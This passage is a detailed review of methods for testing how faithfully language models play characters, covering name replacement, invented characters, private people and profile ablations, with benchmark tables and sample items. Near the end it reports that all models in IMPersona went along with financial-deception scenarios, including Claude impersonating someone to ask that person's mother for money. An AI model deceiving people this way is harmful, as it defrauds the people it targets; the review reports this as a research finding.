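Hiding a character's name leaves many clues in place, because a model playing Draco Malfoy still reads about Potter and Longbottom. Replacing every name changes the other characters' names too. The measured effect ranges from no drop to a drop of more than 40 percentage points. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether the model still has the information it needs without the familiar names.

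### Six tests with new names

Jiang and Ferraro (2026), in *Beyond Math*, tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 on six existing tests of how well a model understands characters. They first posted the paper in 2024, and the models date from that year. They tried three kinds of replacement, shown here on a line from *Friends*:

| Replacement | The line |
|---|---|
| None | "Phoebe, honey, if you hate it so much…" |
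| Placeholder | "Speaker A, honey, if you hate it so much…" |
| Name from the same culture | "Susan, honey, if you hate it so much…" |
| Name from another culture | "Xiaomei, honey, if you hate it so much…" |

Replacing the names with ones from another culture worked best at stopping the models from recognising an excerpt's source, so the researchers used Chinese names when comparing the six tests.

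In one test, the model reads a television scene without the speakers' names and has to work out who is talking. In another, it picks the trait that best fits a character in a passage from a classic novel. The remaining tasks are to find the words that refer to the culprit in an episode of *CSI*, work out whom a word such as "his" refers to in a film script, find the answer to a question in a scene from *Friends*, and summarise a television episode. Each cell gives the score with the original names, then the score with the new ones:

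| Task | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the speaker | 78.2 → 32.0 | 61.4 → 31.9 | 60.8 → 29.7 |
| Finding the culprit in *CSI* | 50.1 → 32.9 | 48.3 → 34.7 | 45.1 → 29.8 |
| Summarising an episode | 37.5 → 28.7 | 40.1 → 25.9 | 35.6 → 19.3 |
| Linking mentions in film scripts | 58.3 → 49.6 | 56.7 → 48.3 | 47.4 → 34.6 |
| Questions about *Friends* | 44.3 → 38.6 | 45.7 → 42.9 | 42.8 → 39.4 |
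| Judging personality in novels | 56.0 → 52.0 | 62.0 → 46.0 | 44.0 → 40.0 |

The scores for speakers, *Friends* questions and personality are percentages of correct answers. The culprit and film-script tasks use F1, which combines the share of the correct mentions the model found with the share of its answers that were correct. The summary score measures how many words the model's summary has in common with a published recap.

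Every score fell, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o lost 46.2 points at naming speakers and only 4 at judging personality. Jiang and Ferraro suggest that tasks about who did or said something depend on memorised links between names and lines, while tasks about motives encourage the model to infer. A simpler explanation fits about as well. The answer to a speaker question is itself one of the changed names, while the answer to a personality question is a word like "analytical", which stays the same whatever the character is called.

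Judging personality from a passage is also the task closest to what a persona-fidelity test is supposed to measure, but the sample may be very small. Every personality score in the paper is an even whole number, which suggests about 50 questions. If so, GPT-4o and DeepSeek each answered two fewer questions correctly after the names were replaced, and Llama answered eight fewer. Llama may have relied more on prior knowledge of the novels, but with so few questions it's hard to be confident that the models differ.

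The *CSI* result is also odd because GPT-4o's score fell by 17.2 points even though the culprits kept their names. Jiang and Ferraro replaced only the main characters' names, because minor characters and passers-by can be dozens of times more numerous, and in *CSI* the main characters are the investigators. A model that remembered Peter Berglund as the murderer in his episode, for example, could still have named him. Perhaps the investigators' familiar names had helped GPT-4o to recognise the episode, or simply to rule out Grissom and his colleagues as suspects.

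Part of the fall in the summary scores could come from the scoring itself. If the published recap still calls a character Monica, a summary that calls her Bojing loses credit for a correct sentence. The researchers don't mention renaming the recaps.

### Why naming a speaker requires knowing the cast

The speaker test comes from *TVShowGuess* (Sang, Mou and colleagues, 2022). The researchers wanted to know whether a model could come to understand characters over a whole series, so in their version it has access to all the earlier scenes. Two of them noted what a person would need to know to identify each of 318 characters in 105 scenes from *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*. More than 60% of the cases required knowledge of the character's past.

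In a stairwell scene from *The Big Bang Theory*, either Leonard or Penny mentions a plan with "the guys" to invest in Stuart's comic book store, and asks whether that's okay. Nothing in the scene shows which of them is speaking. A viewer knows it's Leonard because he discussed the investment with his friends in an earlier scene.

Jiang and Ferraro had the models work from the excerpt alone. A model could fill in the earlier episodes from its training when the excerpt kept the original names. When the names are replaced, even a model with perfect recall may recognise the scene and know that Leonard is speaking, but it has to answer with one of the new names and doesn't know which one is his. It has to guess unless somebody in the scene addresses him by name, or it can identify everyone else and pick the name left over.

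The scores with Chinese names look a lot like guessing. GPT-4o was about 17 points ahead of the other two models with the original names, but all three scored between 29.7% and 32.0% with Chinese names. In Sang and colleagues' version, the options are the main characters who appear in the scene, so guessing would get a third right in a scene with three of them. Jiang and Ferraro don't report a guessing rate, so this is only an inference. But if the models were mostly guessing, the 46.2-point fall measures how far above chance GPT-4o had been, and doesn't show whether it had used a shortcut or knowledge that the task was designed to require.

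To replace the missing information, the researchers had GPT-4 read dialogue from the series and write a short description of each character. GPT-4 described Monica as "Responsible, caring, and organized" and Phoebe as quirky and a free spirit. Adding these descriptions to the prompt made little difference.

This is weaker evidence of reliance on recall than it may seem, because the descriptions cover personality but leave out nearly everything about family, jobs and past events, which most cases require. For example, a model can't infer from a description of Ross as insecure and somewhat neurotic that he has a son called Ben. The paper's chart also appears to show results with the descriptions added to the original script, where describing Monica as organised would add little if the model had already learned about her in training. A fairer test would supply either a cast list under the new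 names, including relationships and important past events, or the earlier scenes with the same names replaced.

GPT-4 also described the *Friends* cast from a scene in which the characters had been renamed, and it captured much of their personalities. It called Phoebe "offbeat and unusual" and Rachel impulsive. GPT-4 may have inferred these traits from the dialogue, which would be encouraging for persona tests. But it may also have recognised Rachel, because the scene includes her flight from her wedding, one of the best-known events in the series.

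### The check on human readers

To test whether new names make a scene harder to follow, Jiang and Ferraro asked three graduate students to answer 100 multiple-choice questions about short excerpts, first with the original names and then with the new ones.

| Student | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| Had never watched the series | 46.2% | 47.1% |
| Had never watched the series | 60.7% | 58.0% |
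| Knew the series | 86.6% | 84.4% |

The main text gives the largest change as 2.2 points, but the paper's table shows a fall of 2.7 and the appendix mentions 7.2. All three figures are far smaller than GPT-4o's drop at naming speakers. None of the students thought the new names had made a question unsolvable. In a second exercise, they read each renamed excerpt alongside the official answer, and in 300 judgments they never found that the answer had changed or become ambiguous.

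This is decent evidence that the renamed excerpts still make sense and that the answer key is still right. Jiang and Ferraro also attribute any fall in a model's score to its reliance on verbatim memory, but that doesn't follow from the students' results. Two of the students knew nothing about the cast beforehand, so renaming should have left their scores about the same whether the models were using a shortcut or legitimate background knowledge.

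The third student is a more interesting comparison because, like GPT-4o, this student knew the series. The third student did much better than the other two, which suggests that knowing the cast helps a lot on these questions, and scored only 2.2 points lower with the new names. But all three students saw the original version first, so this student could have remembered the answers or compared the two versions to work out which new name stood for whom. GPT-4o had no such help. Testing several fans would give a better comparison, especially if half of them saw the new names first.

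A control for the models themselves would be to replace the names in a text that they can't have read, such as an unpublished sitcom script. The fall on that text shows what renaming costs when there is nothing to recall:

effect of familiarity = (F − F′) − (U − U′)

F and F′ are the scores on the famous text before and after renaming, and U and U′ are the scores on the unknown one. If a model lost ten points on *Friends* and three on the unpublished script, familiarity with *Friends* would account for seven. Jiang and Ferraro's experiment has no such control, so it doesn't show how many of GPT-4o's 46.2 points would remain.

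### Smaller losses when the prompt has the facts

Renaming lowers scores much less when the text contains everything needed for the answer. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) wrote twelve questions about each of the introductions to 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme. On 400 questions whose correct answers stayed the same, replacing only the names lowered three models' scores by 1.3 to 3.8 points, and only the largest drop was statistically significant. Wikipedia articles aren't stories, but the comparison supports the suspicion that much of the loss in the speaker test came from missing information.

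Tighidet and colleagues also checked how often the models' wrong answers were facts from the original article. They had replaced names, numbers and dates together, which changed many of the correct answers. Across nine models, only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers to questions that required reasoning matched the original article. Familiar material seems to help a model work with a text even when the model isn't recalling the answer. A lower score after renaming is therefore evidence that familiarity matters, but it doesn't prove that the model had been answering from memory.

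*Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers*, an October 2026 study of mock politeness, is closer to a persona test. All its scenes come from one Chinese television drama, *Empresses in the Palace*, in which the Emperor's consorts compete at court. In one scene, a consort congratulates "Sister Fucha", a rival who has become pregnant within days, on her good luck. This sounds kind, but everyone present knows that the Emperor has hardly visited Fucha, so the speaker is hinting that the child isn't his.

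The multiple-choice questions ask what the speaker really means, what a particular listener privately concludes, or whether the politeness is genuine. The prompt includes the scene, each character's rank and a one-line description of each character. A model therefore still has a good deal of information about the cast after the names change, much as a role-playing agent has a profile. The researchers made two complete sets of new names and tested each model on 508 questions from 170 scenes:

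| Model | Original names | First new set | Second new set | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 67.9% | 58.1% | 58.3% | −9.74 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56.5% | 52.4% | 53.0% | −3.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.2% | 32.1% | 32.9% | −3.74 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.8% | 56.7% | 59.8% | −3.54 |
| Qwen3-8B after training on the task | 63.4% | 64.2% | 64.0% | +0.69 |

A loss of 3.5 points is about 18 questions, and Qwen3.8-Max lost about 50 questions. These effects are modest compared with those in the speaker test, but large enough to change a ranking. Qwen3.8-Max was six points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro with the original names and level with it on average after renaming. The original scores would have misled someone choosing between the two models to play newly written characters.

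The trained version of Qwen3-8B did no worse when the names were replaced. It may have learned to read mock politeness without relying on them, and it also improved slightly on Chinese and English sarcasm tests unrelated to the drama. But its training material came from the same drama and cast, so it could also have learned to recognise the characters from their ranks and relationships, which renaming doesn't change. It may even have recognised particular scenes. The researchers kept the training episodes separate from those in their hidden test, but the renaming test used the public questions, and they don't report a similar separation for those.

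The other four models may also have recognised scenes, since all the dialogue and plot remained and *Empresses in the Palace* has a source novel and plenty of published commentary. As with name hiding, recognising the characters would make the measured loss smaller than the full effect of prior knowledge. The models answered with extended reasoning switched off, and it's unclear whether turning it on would help them manage without the names or work out who the characters are.

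### How to replace names well

Careless replacement can lower scores for reasons unrelated to memory. The first step is to list every form of each character's name, including nicknames, surnames and titles, and decide which belong to the same person. Jiang and Ferraro's list for *The Count of Monte Cristo* turns "The Count" into Nüxia and "Monte Cristo" into Mingxia, so one man becomes two. The priest Faria also gets two names, Fanli and Fangli. A reader unfamiliar with the novel could easily confuse who did what. Forms of address need the same care. If Fucha gets a new name, "Sister Fucha" has to change with it, but "Sister" should stay because it shows how the women speak to each other.

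The new names must not clash with names already in the story. In the English list for *Friends*, Ross becomes Benjamin, although he has a son called Ben. The sample replacement for Phoebe is Susan, which is already the name of Ross's ex-wife's partner. A reversible map catches such errors. Each old name has exactly one new name, which appears nowhere else in the text, and a program that applies the map backwards must recover the original exactly. The program should replace only whole words, because otherwise replacing "Ross" will also change the last four letters of "across".

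Replacement names also work best when they have no associations of their own. In *WHODUNIT*, Gupta (2025) renamed the characters in old detective stories after *Harry Potter* characters or film stars, then asked models to find the culprit. The abstract reports lower accuracy for some well-known names, but the results section reports an increase. Either way, naming a murderer Hermione Granger adds the model's knowledge of her to its knowledge of the original story. Tighidet and colleagues checked Wikipedia and the web to make sure that their invented names didn't belong to anyone.

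Pronouns have to agree with the new names. Jiang and Ferraro say that their Chinese names preserve each character's gender, but the names they list for *Friends* are the ones they label as gender-swapped. Monica became Bojing, and GPT-4 then referred to her as "he". The simplest solution is to choose a name of the same gender and keep the pronouns. Switching the gender might disguise a character better, but then words like "she", "sister" and "wife" have to change too, which may alter the meaning of a scene about dating or marriage.

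Minor characters and places can identify a story too. A scene that mentions Koothrappali is recognisable as *The Big Bang Theory* even if Sheldon is renamed. Mixing real and invented names may also make a model less accurate. When Tighidet and colleagues replaced a growing share of the names, numbers and dates in their articles, accuracy fell until about half had changed and then partly recovered. They suggest that the real names left in a half-changed article lead the model to recall facts that the text now contradicts. Related words, such as a country and the adjective for its people, have to change together. The researchers also softened some descriptions that fit only one person, such as "the greatest sprinter", which identifies a particular athlete under any name.

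Some passages depend on the original name. In the second *Harry Potter* novel, Tom Marvolo Riddle rearranges the letters of his name to spell "I am Lord Voldemort", and no ordinary replacement name preserves the anagram. The tester could write a new one, but it's usually easier to drop the question. In the mock-politeness test, the researchers excluded 17 of 525 questions because they depended on a name or still had a problem after review.

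Using two independent sets of names shows how much the result depends on the names chosen. DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 5.1 points with one set and 2.0 with the other, so a study using only one set could have reported either loss. If the two sets give very different results, more sets are needed for a reliable average.

The last step before testing is to check that the answers are still correct after renaming. In the mock-politeness study, two language models compared the original and renamed versions for changes in meaning. They didn't see the answers, so they couldn't just approve whatever supported the answer key. The researchers corrected the problems the models flagged, checked them again and finalized the questions before testing. People should probably read the renamed text too. Tighidet and colleagues' human annotators had to correct almost half of the questions and answers that a language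 model had drafted, and the team estimates that annotation took about two hours per article.

A persona-fidelity test has to use the same name map in the profile, the dialogue, the answer options and the reference answer. If a character is Hermione in the profile and Alice in the scene, the model may not connect the two. The recognition check described for name hiding is just as useful here, because a model that reads about Alice, a diligent young witch whose two best friends are boys, may well identify her as Hermione.

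## Does testing on invented characters or private people solve the problem?

A model may recognise Hermione from her friends, school and habits even after a tester hides or replaces the names. The tester can avoid this by choosing someone who isn't in the model's training data, such as a character invented for the test, a private person, or a character in a novel published after the model was trained. But the tester then loses the fan ratings and published scenes that make famous characters convenient, and has to get the right answers from somewhere else.

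Testing on unfamiliar people is another way to estimate how much prior knowledge helps. If it helps a lot, models should play famous characters better than unfamiliar ones. In a controlled comparison from 2026, models played the famous characters hardly any better.

### Known and invented characters with matching profiles

*Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared 109 well-known characters with 102 invented ones. The known characters come from 34 works, including *Harry Potter*, *Breaking Bad* and *Naruto*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarised each character's page on Fandom, a site that hosts fan encyclopedias, into a profile with 28 fields. These cover personal attributes (name, age, gender, origin and appearance), personality, relationships, motivations and abilities.

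To create source material for the invented characters, the researchers randomly combined ages, occupations, family circumstances and other details, and had Claude reject combinations that made no sense. GPT-oss-120B then wrote stories about these characters, with three in each story, and Claude summarised the material into the same 28 fields. The resulting profiles averaged 551 words and 135 separate facts, compared with 622 words and 160 facts for the known characters.

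Five instruction-tuned models played the characters in both groups on two benchmarks, and GPT-4o judged the results. In PersonaGym, a model plays one character and answers one question at a time, and the judge scores its answers from 1 to 5. In CoSER, three characters from the same work act out a scene, which lasted 18 turns in this study. CoSER normally uses scenes from novels, but Jun and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write new ones from the profiles.

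| Model | PersonaGym, known | PersonaGym, invented | CoSER, known | CoSER, invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.50 | 4.43 | 20.67 | 23.44 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.66 | 4.62 | 33.30 | 35.00 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.58 | 4.53 | 31.30 | 33.30 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 4.68 | 4.68 | 22.77 | 24.78 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.53 | 4.54 | 38.10 | 42.63 |

Known characters led by at most 0.07 points on PersonaGym, though the leads were statistically significant for Qwen3-8B and Mistral. On CoSER, invented characters led with all five models, by 1.7 to 4.5 points, but only DeepSeek's gap was significant. That gap may be overstated, because DeepSeek's three component scores in the paper's appendix average 39.10 for known characters and 41.63 for invented ones, a difference of only 2.5 points.

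The benchmarks could detect differences between other kinds of character. Immoral characters scored 5.9 to 9.2 points lower than moral ones on CoSER, and the difference was significant for every model.

### Swapping the personal attributes

Jun and colleagues also tested whether a famous identity matters when the rest of the profile stays the same. They paired each known character with the invented character whose profile was most similar, then swapped the two characters' personal attributes. For example, Hermione's ambitions, friendships and skills might go under the name, age and appearance of an invented nurse, and the nurse's would go under Hermione's.

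If the famous names had been raising scores, the known characters should have lost more from the swap than the invented ones. On PersonaGym, Qwen3-235B's scores fell by 0.17 points for known characters and 0.18 for invented ones, while DeepSeek's fell by 0.16 and 0.11. On CoSER, no change was much larger than one point. The researchers attribute the small losses to conflicts between the new attributes and the rest of the profile. That seems right, since a nurse's age and origin may not fit a schoolgirl's friendships.

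The swap has the same weakness as name hiding, because the list of relationships can still include Harry and Ron. A model might recognise Hermione under the nurse's name and perform just as well. The experiment is good evidence that a famous name adds little to a long profile, but it doesn't rule out that the model used what it already knew about the character.

### Why famous characters had no advantage

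The simplest explanation is that the profiles left little for prior knowledge to add. Jun and colleagues limit their conclusion to rich profiles and say that familiarity may still matter when the description is sparse or poor. A 600-word profile with a field for each Big Five trait states how anxious and kind Hermione is, which InCharacter's three-sentence description doesn't. When GPT-3.5 was given only names in RoleAgentBench, it did much better on famous series than on less famous ones.

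The tests also had no published answers for a model to recall, because Gemini's scenes were new and the judge checked the performances against the profiles. In LifeChoice, the right answer is what the character did in the book, so we can't infer from Jun and colleagues' result how much recall helps there.

PersonaGym could hardly have shown a large advantage from knowing the character, because both groups averaged between 4.65 and 4.91 out of 5 on its measure of consistency with the persona. Even perfect answers would have raised the average by at most about a third of a point.

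GPT-4o gave all the main scores, and its training data probably covered the famous characters well. It might therefore detect when a model's Hermione departs from the novels, but it has no independent information about an invented nurse. Human annotators rated two models' performances of a fifth of the characters and also found only small differences between the groups. On CoSER, they slightly preferred the known characters with one model and the invented ones with the other. But only one person rated each performance, so these ratings are a modest check on GPT-4o's scores.

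The invented characters may also be easier to play. Language models wrote their stories and profiles, so the characters may resemble the people models tend to write about. Their profiles also contain about 25 fewer facts to contradict, which matters on CoSER because the judge deducts points for faults. If being easier to play raised the invented characters' scores by three points, and prior knowledge raised the famous characters' scores by two, the invented characters would lead by one point and prior knowledge would seem not to help.

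Jun and colleagues suggest that prior knowledge helps in short interviews but hurts in long scenes. As they lengthened the CoSER scenes from 6 to 24 turns, performance on known characters declined relative to invented ones. They also measured Qwen3-8B's attention, which is how heavily the model weighs each earlier part of the text when it produces the next token. In longer scenes, the model gave more weight to its own output and less to the other dialogue. It also weighted its own output more heavily for known characters than for invented ones.

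They interpret this as growing reliance on prior knowledge. But the weight on the profile also rose slightly for both groups, and was a little higher for known characters at every length. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model was relying on prior knowledge of Hermione at the expense of her profile. The loss of ground in long scenes seems real, but its cause is unclear.

### A test with no famous characters

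*HEART-Bench* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is built entirely on eleven invented people. For each Big Five trait, one character is extremely high and another extremely low, and the eleventh is average on all five. Claude wrote 1,000 memories for each character, covering ages 6 to 50. The test pairs every character with the same 64 situations. Experts discarded some unsuitable pairings, which left 673 multiple-choice questions.

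Each question gives the character's occupation, a situation and four responses. One response is the target character's, and the other three are from other characters in the same situation. In one example, all four characters file the same complaint about an injustice in the community. The responses differ in whether the character also gathers allies, moralises or blames people. The target is very introverted and keeps a polite distance, so the right answer is the one in which the character prepares alone and writes concisely.

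The model doesn't see the personality profile. It has to infer the character's personality from the memories that a search program retrieves, usually 30 of them. Peng and colleagues tested 16 models, of which Gemini 3.8 Flash did best:

| Information given to Gemini 3.8 Flash | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Occupation only | 25.9% |
| Occupation and retrieved memories | 64.9% |
| Occupation and personality profile | 73.0% |
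| Occupation, profile and memories | 77.7% |

Random guessing would get 25% right, and all 16 models scored between 24.5% and 29.1% without memories. This suggests that the models neither knew these people nor could infer the answers from their occupations or the wording of the options. Tests built on famous characters often fail this no-memory check. The memories also had to belong to the right person. On a subset of 176 questions, the models averaged 42.6% with the target's memories and 23.5% with another character's memories of similar situations.

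Four psychology undergraduates answered 150 of the questions using the same retrieved memories and scored 80.8%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 64.0% on them. The students answered the questions in sequence and could compare them, so they may have built up a picture of each character, which the models couldn't do. Still, the students' score shows that the memories usually contained enough information to find the right answer, and even the best model often failed to use it.

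The reference answers are less reliable than the finding that the models did not recall the characters. Models from three companies proposed a response for each character and situation. Three experts compared the proposals, and a senior expert settled disagreements and edited or rewrote responses where necessary. A Gemini model had drafted 497 of the 673 final answers, and Gemini models also took the top three places, so the answers may have favoured them. But the Gemini models led the others by 18.0 points even on questions whose answers came from Claude or GPT. Their lead was 3.7 points larger on questions with Gemini's answers, and that difference could be chance. The use of Gemini's answers therefore explains little of the lead.

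A second team of three experts checked 176 questions without seeing the answers, and all three picked the official answer on 89.2% of them. They agreed on which response best fits a personality the researchers had specified in advance. But none of the characters lived through the situation, so there is no record of what such a person would really have done.

### Impersonating people to their friends

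With private people, the tester can ask the person or someone who knows them. In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) had models impersonate 12 people in text chats with their acquaintances. Each of the 114 participants chatted for three minutes with either the real person or a model, then decided which it was and rated their confidence. Some chats began with a general topic, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, while others required personal knowledge, such as a favourite holiday.

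Participants, who were acquaintances of the person being imitated, believed they were talking to the real person in only 5.4% of chats with GPT-4o and 25.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models had a sample of the person's messages and a system for looking up memories in years of past conversations. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, reached 44.4% after the researchers trained it on the person's messages and gave it the same memory system. When participants were talking to the real person, they believed it in 70.5% of chats.

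The pass rate measures how human the model sounds as well as how closely it resembles the person. GPT-4o tended to write polished, professional messages, and all the prompted models were too enthusiastic. A model could fail for sounding this way even if it knew a great deal about the person. The memory system raised the trained Llama's ratings on personal topics from 3.50 to 4.17 out of 7, but lowered them on general topics from 3.48 to 3.19. Shi and colleagues noticed that models sometimes forced remembered details into conversations where they didn't belong.

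The 44.4% doesn't measure inference from a profile either, because the researchers had trained the model on the person's own writing. They deliberately gave it the kind of prior knowledge that a model already has about Hermione. Claude's 25.0% is closer to an ordinary persona test, but that model is now about two years old.

### Predicting 1,000 people's answers

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, simulated 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours about their life and views. They also answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and did so again two weeks later. A model then had to predict each person's first set of answers. The original analysis used GPT-4o, but the revised version uses Claude Opus 5.5:

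| Basis for the prediction | Correct survey answers |
|---|---|
| Always the sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| A short paragraph the person wrote | 59.7% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The last row is a sensible standard, since a model can't reasonably be expected to predict people more consistently than they answer. The original study's best-known result uses it. *Conditional Endorsement*, a 2026 simulation of Canadian adults, is one of the papers that repeat that result, saying the interview-based agents predicted participants' answers 85% as accurately as participants reproduced them. In the revised figures, the equivalent is 69.4 divided by 79.5, or about 87%, but always giving the most common answer would score about 75% on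 the same scale.

For people who weren't famous, a short paragraph of self-description was no more useful than knowing what most people say. This is probably the most important result for persona tests, and it supports Jun and colleagues' decision to limit their conclusion to rich profiles.

With interviews and surveys, the simulations predicted Big Five scores with an average error of 0.47 points on a scale of 1 to 5. With demographic facts, the error was 0.65, no better than giving everyone the sample average. But in games where participants divided or risked real money, none of the prompted simulations did better than predicting the average choice. Being able to predict what someone says about trust may therefore not be enough to predict whom they trust with money.

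Even when a test uses private people, the model may find the answer in the profile instead of inferring it. Park and colleagues removed 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions. The interviews still stated the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions, and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Scoring these two groups separately would let a tester measure inference alone.

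### Do scores on famous characters predict scores on private people?

Peng and Chen argue that scores on fictional characters carry over more reliably to lesser-known people when the names are hidden. This is plausible, but they tested only fictional characters. No published study appears to have scored the same models on famous characters and on private people, then checked whether the same models rank highest on both.

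The nearest evidence comes from Zhou, Huang and colleagues, in *CHARACTERBENCH*. Ten people chatted in Chinese with ten models, each playing two characters, and scored them. The researchers then compared the resulting ranking of the models with the rankings from three benchmarks. A correlation of 1 would mean that a benchmark put the models in the same order as the people did:

| Benchmark | Agreement on fictional characters | Agreement on other characters |
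|---|---|---|
| CharacterEval | 0.19 | −0.34 |
| SocialBench | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| CharacterBench | 0.83 | 0.53 |

CharacterEval and SocialBench were much worse at predicting how people would rank the models on other characters. This fits the suspicion that a model that plays Malfoy well may not play a bus driver well. But Zhou and colleagues' "other" characters included celebrities, everyday roles such as friends and therapists, and non-humans such as animals. Models have read a great deal about many celebrities, and "a friend" is a role rather than a particular private person.

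The numbers are also very uncertain. With only ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be unlikely by chance, and only CharacterBench's 0.83 does. CharacterBench includes everyday roles, yet its agreement also fell, so the human rankings of those characters may have been less reliable.

Skill at playing fictional characters might not transfer to real people, for reasons unrelated to recall. *PersonaArena* (2026) points out that fictional characters often have more exaggerated traits than real people. A model could capture Sheldon Cooper's arrogance but be unable to portray someone who is occasionally a little impatient. A test of transfer would have to use the same kinds of questions and equally rich profiles for both groups. *TwinVoice* (2025) partly meets this requirement by including social media users, people in private conversations and narrative characters in a single benchmark,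 but the material and situations differ between groups.

### Choosing people the model hasn't met

| | Invented characters | Private people | Characters in new fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Expert checking | Interviews and recruitment | Careful reading and annotation |
| Privacy risk | Very low | High | Very low |
| Source of right answers | Experts' judgement | The person, or people who know them | The author's text |
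| Likely to stay unseen | Until the test is public | While the data stay private | Until models train on the book or its reviews |

New fiction is the easiest replacement for an existing test because the author has already decided what the characters say and do. *PsyMem* (2025) used 50 characters from novels published after June 2024, with ten scenes for each. This was a sensible precaution at the time, but the novels may now be in newer models' training data, so a fixed set of new books needs regular replacement. *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (2025) describes a plan to release its processing code so that others could collect newly published books. Unpublished stories, which ANIMASK also used, can stay useful for longer if nobody puts them online.

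Choosing old novels that few people read is riskier, because a model can still have learned them in training. GPT-4 filled in far more missing names in novels from before 1923 than in recent bestsellers. *ArcANE* (2026) uses seven characters from *He Knew He Was Right* and *The Odd Women* to check whether popularity affects its results. Both are Victorian novels long out of copyright, so their full texts are freely available online.

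Invented characters are easy to generate but take a lot of work to check. The eleven characters in HEART-Bench required a team of four experts, plus separate teams to review the situations and audit the questions. The finished dataset is also public, so later models may train on it. A tester could delay this by publishing a few sample characters and keeping the rest private. Repeating the test without the memories would give some warning, because a model that had learned the answers should score well above 25%.

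Private people provide the best reference answers for attitudes and habits, since they can answer for themselves and repeat the test to show how consistent they are. They are also the hardest to recruit. The system in *Who are you?* (2026) impersonated only the paper's lead author, because collecting years of personal data from other people was impractical. Consent is also complicated, since a message history includes other people's messages. Shi and colleagues excluded messages from anyone who hadn't agreed, and had participants process their own data so nobody else saw the originals.

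A convincing imitation of a private person can also do harm. All the models in IMPersona eventually went along with scenarios involving financial deception. In one, Claude posed as someone recovering from a car accident and asked that person's mother for help with a medical bill. This risk is a strong reason not to release the profiles, but without them other researchers can't repeat the test. Park and colleagues keep their interviews private and share the survey answers only with approved academic researchers.

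A small test on private people would not have to cost much. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and games, so fifty people would cost $3,000, plus the cost of the second round and of running the study. The interviews could probably also be shorter. When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each transcript, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Fifty people would be enough for an initial test of whether the models that play Hermione best are also the best at predicting people nobody has written about.

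## How can the effect of the description be separated from what the model supplies anyway?

A high score for an invented nurse can't come from recall, but it doesn't prove that the model used her profile. If the profile describes her as patient and tactful, a model that ignored it might still score well, because developers train assistants to be patient and tactful. To find out what the profile contributed, the tester has to run the same test without it.

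### Four versions of one test

With a famous character, the model can get help from the name as well as the profile. The tester can include or leave out each of them, which gives four versions of the test. Let S(n, p) be the score, where n is 1 if the prompt contains the name and 0 if it doesn't, and p does the same for the profile. The questions, the judge and the other instructions stay the same. Three differences are especially useful:

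name's effect given the profile = S(1,1) − S(0,1)

profile's effect without the name = S(0,1) − S(0,0)

profile's effect with the name = S(1,1) − S(1,0)

Suppose a model playing Hermione gets these scores out of 100 (the numbers are invented):

| | No profile | Profile |
|---|---|---|
| No name | 50 | 68 |
| Name | 74 | 78 |

The profile adds 18 points without the name but only 4 with it, so the bottom row alone understates how well the model can use a profile. The name and profile together raise the score by 28 points, from 50 to 78. Of these, 4 require the profile, 10 require the name, and either can supply the other 14. Those 14 points come from information that the profile states and the model had already learned, such as Hermione's diligence.

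An ordinary fidelity test reports only the 78. The 18 is more useful for predicting how the model will play a newly written character, because the new character's name gives the model almost no information.

This arithmetic assumes that a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale. If a test is so easy that most scores are near the maximum, whatever the tester adds last will seem to contribute little.

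Most experiments test only two of the four combinations of name and description, each of which can be present or absent. Peng and Chen kept the profile in the prompt and measured the effect of the name, which was 0.092 points out of 5 for GPT-4o. They then added personality types to the prompt, but only with the names hidden, so we don't know whether the types would have helped less with the names visible. RoleAgentBench compares a name alone with a name plus the script. On questions about the characters themselves, the script raised scores by 7.9 percentage points for the famous series and 22.5 for the less famous ones. The smaller gain would make sense if the model could already supply much of the script's content from a famous name, but scores for the famous series also started at 82.5%, which left less room for improvement.

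*ArcANE* makes a similar, more recent comparison. It tests whether a model plays a character correctly at a given point in a novel. For example, when a former bully asks Harry Potter for help, the reference answer is for Harry to refuse early in the series and agree later. Given only the character's identity and the chapter, DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 52.4 out of 100 across 25 characters from five well-known books. Adding a description of how the character had changed up to that chapter raised the average to 62.4. The much smaller Qwen3-8B's average rose from 37.2 to 43.1.

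In a smaller experiment, the researchers cut the description to the name of each psychological scale and a label for the character's current phase, such as "Punitive Justice" for Harry in the first book. This was about one-fortieth of the original length, yet DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3-32B scored within 2.6 points of their results with the full description. The models may have used the label to recall Harry as he was at that stage. The label may also have been enough without any knowledge of Harry, since "Punitive Justice" strongly hints that he will turn the bully away. Giving the same labels to invented characters would help distinguish these explanations.

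### Why the score with neither is rarely zero

The version with no name and no profile still needs some instruction. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests assistants that operate a computer for different simulated users, includes a condition that gives the simulated user no profile, only the instruction "You are a person." A model given that instruction will still get some answers right.

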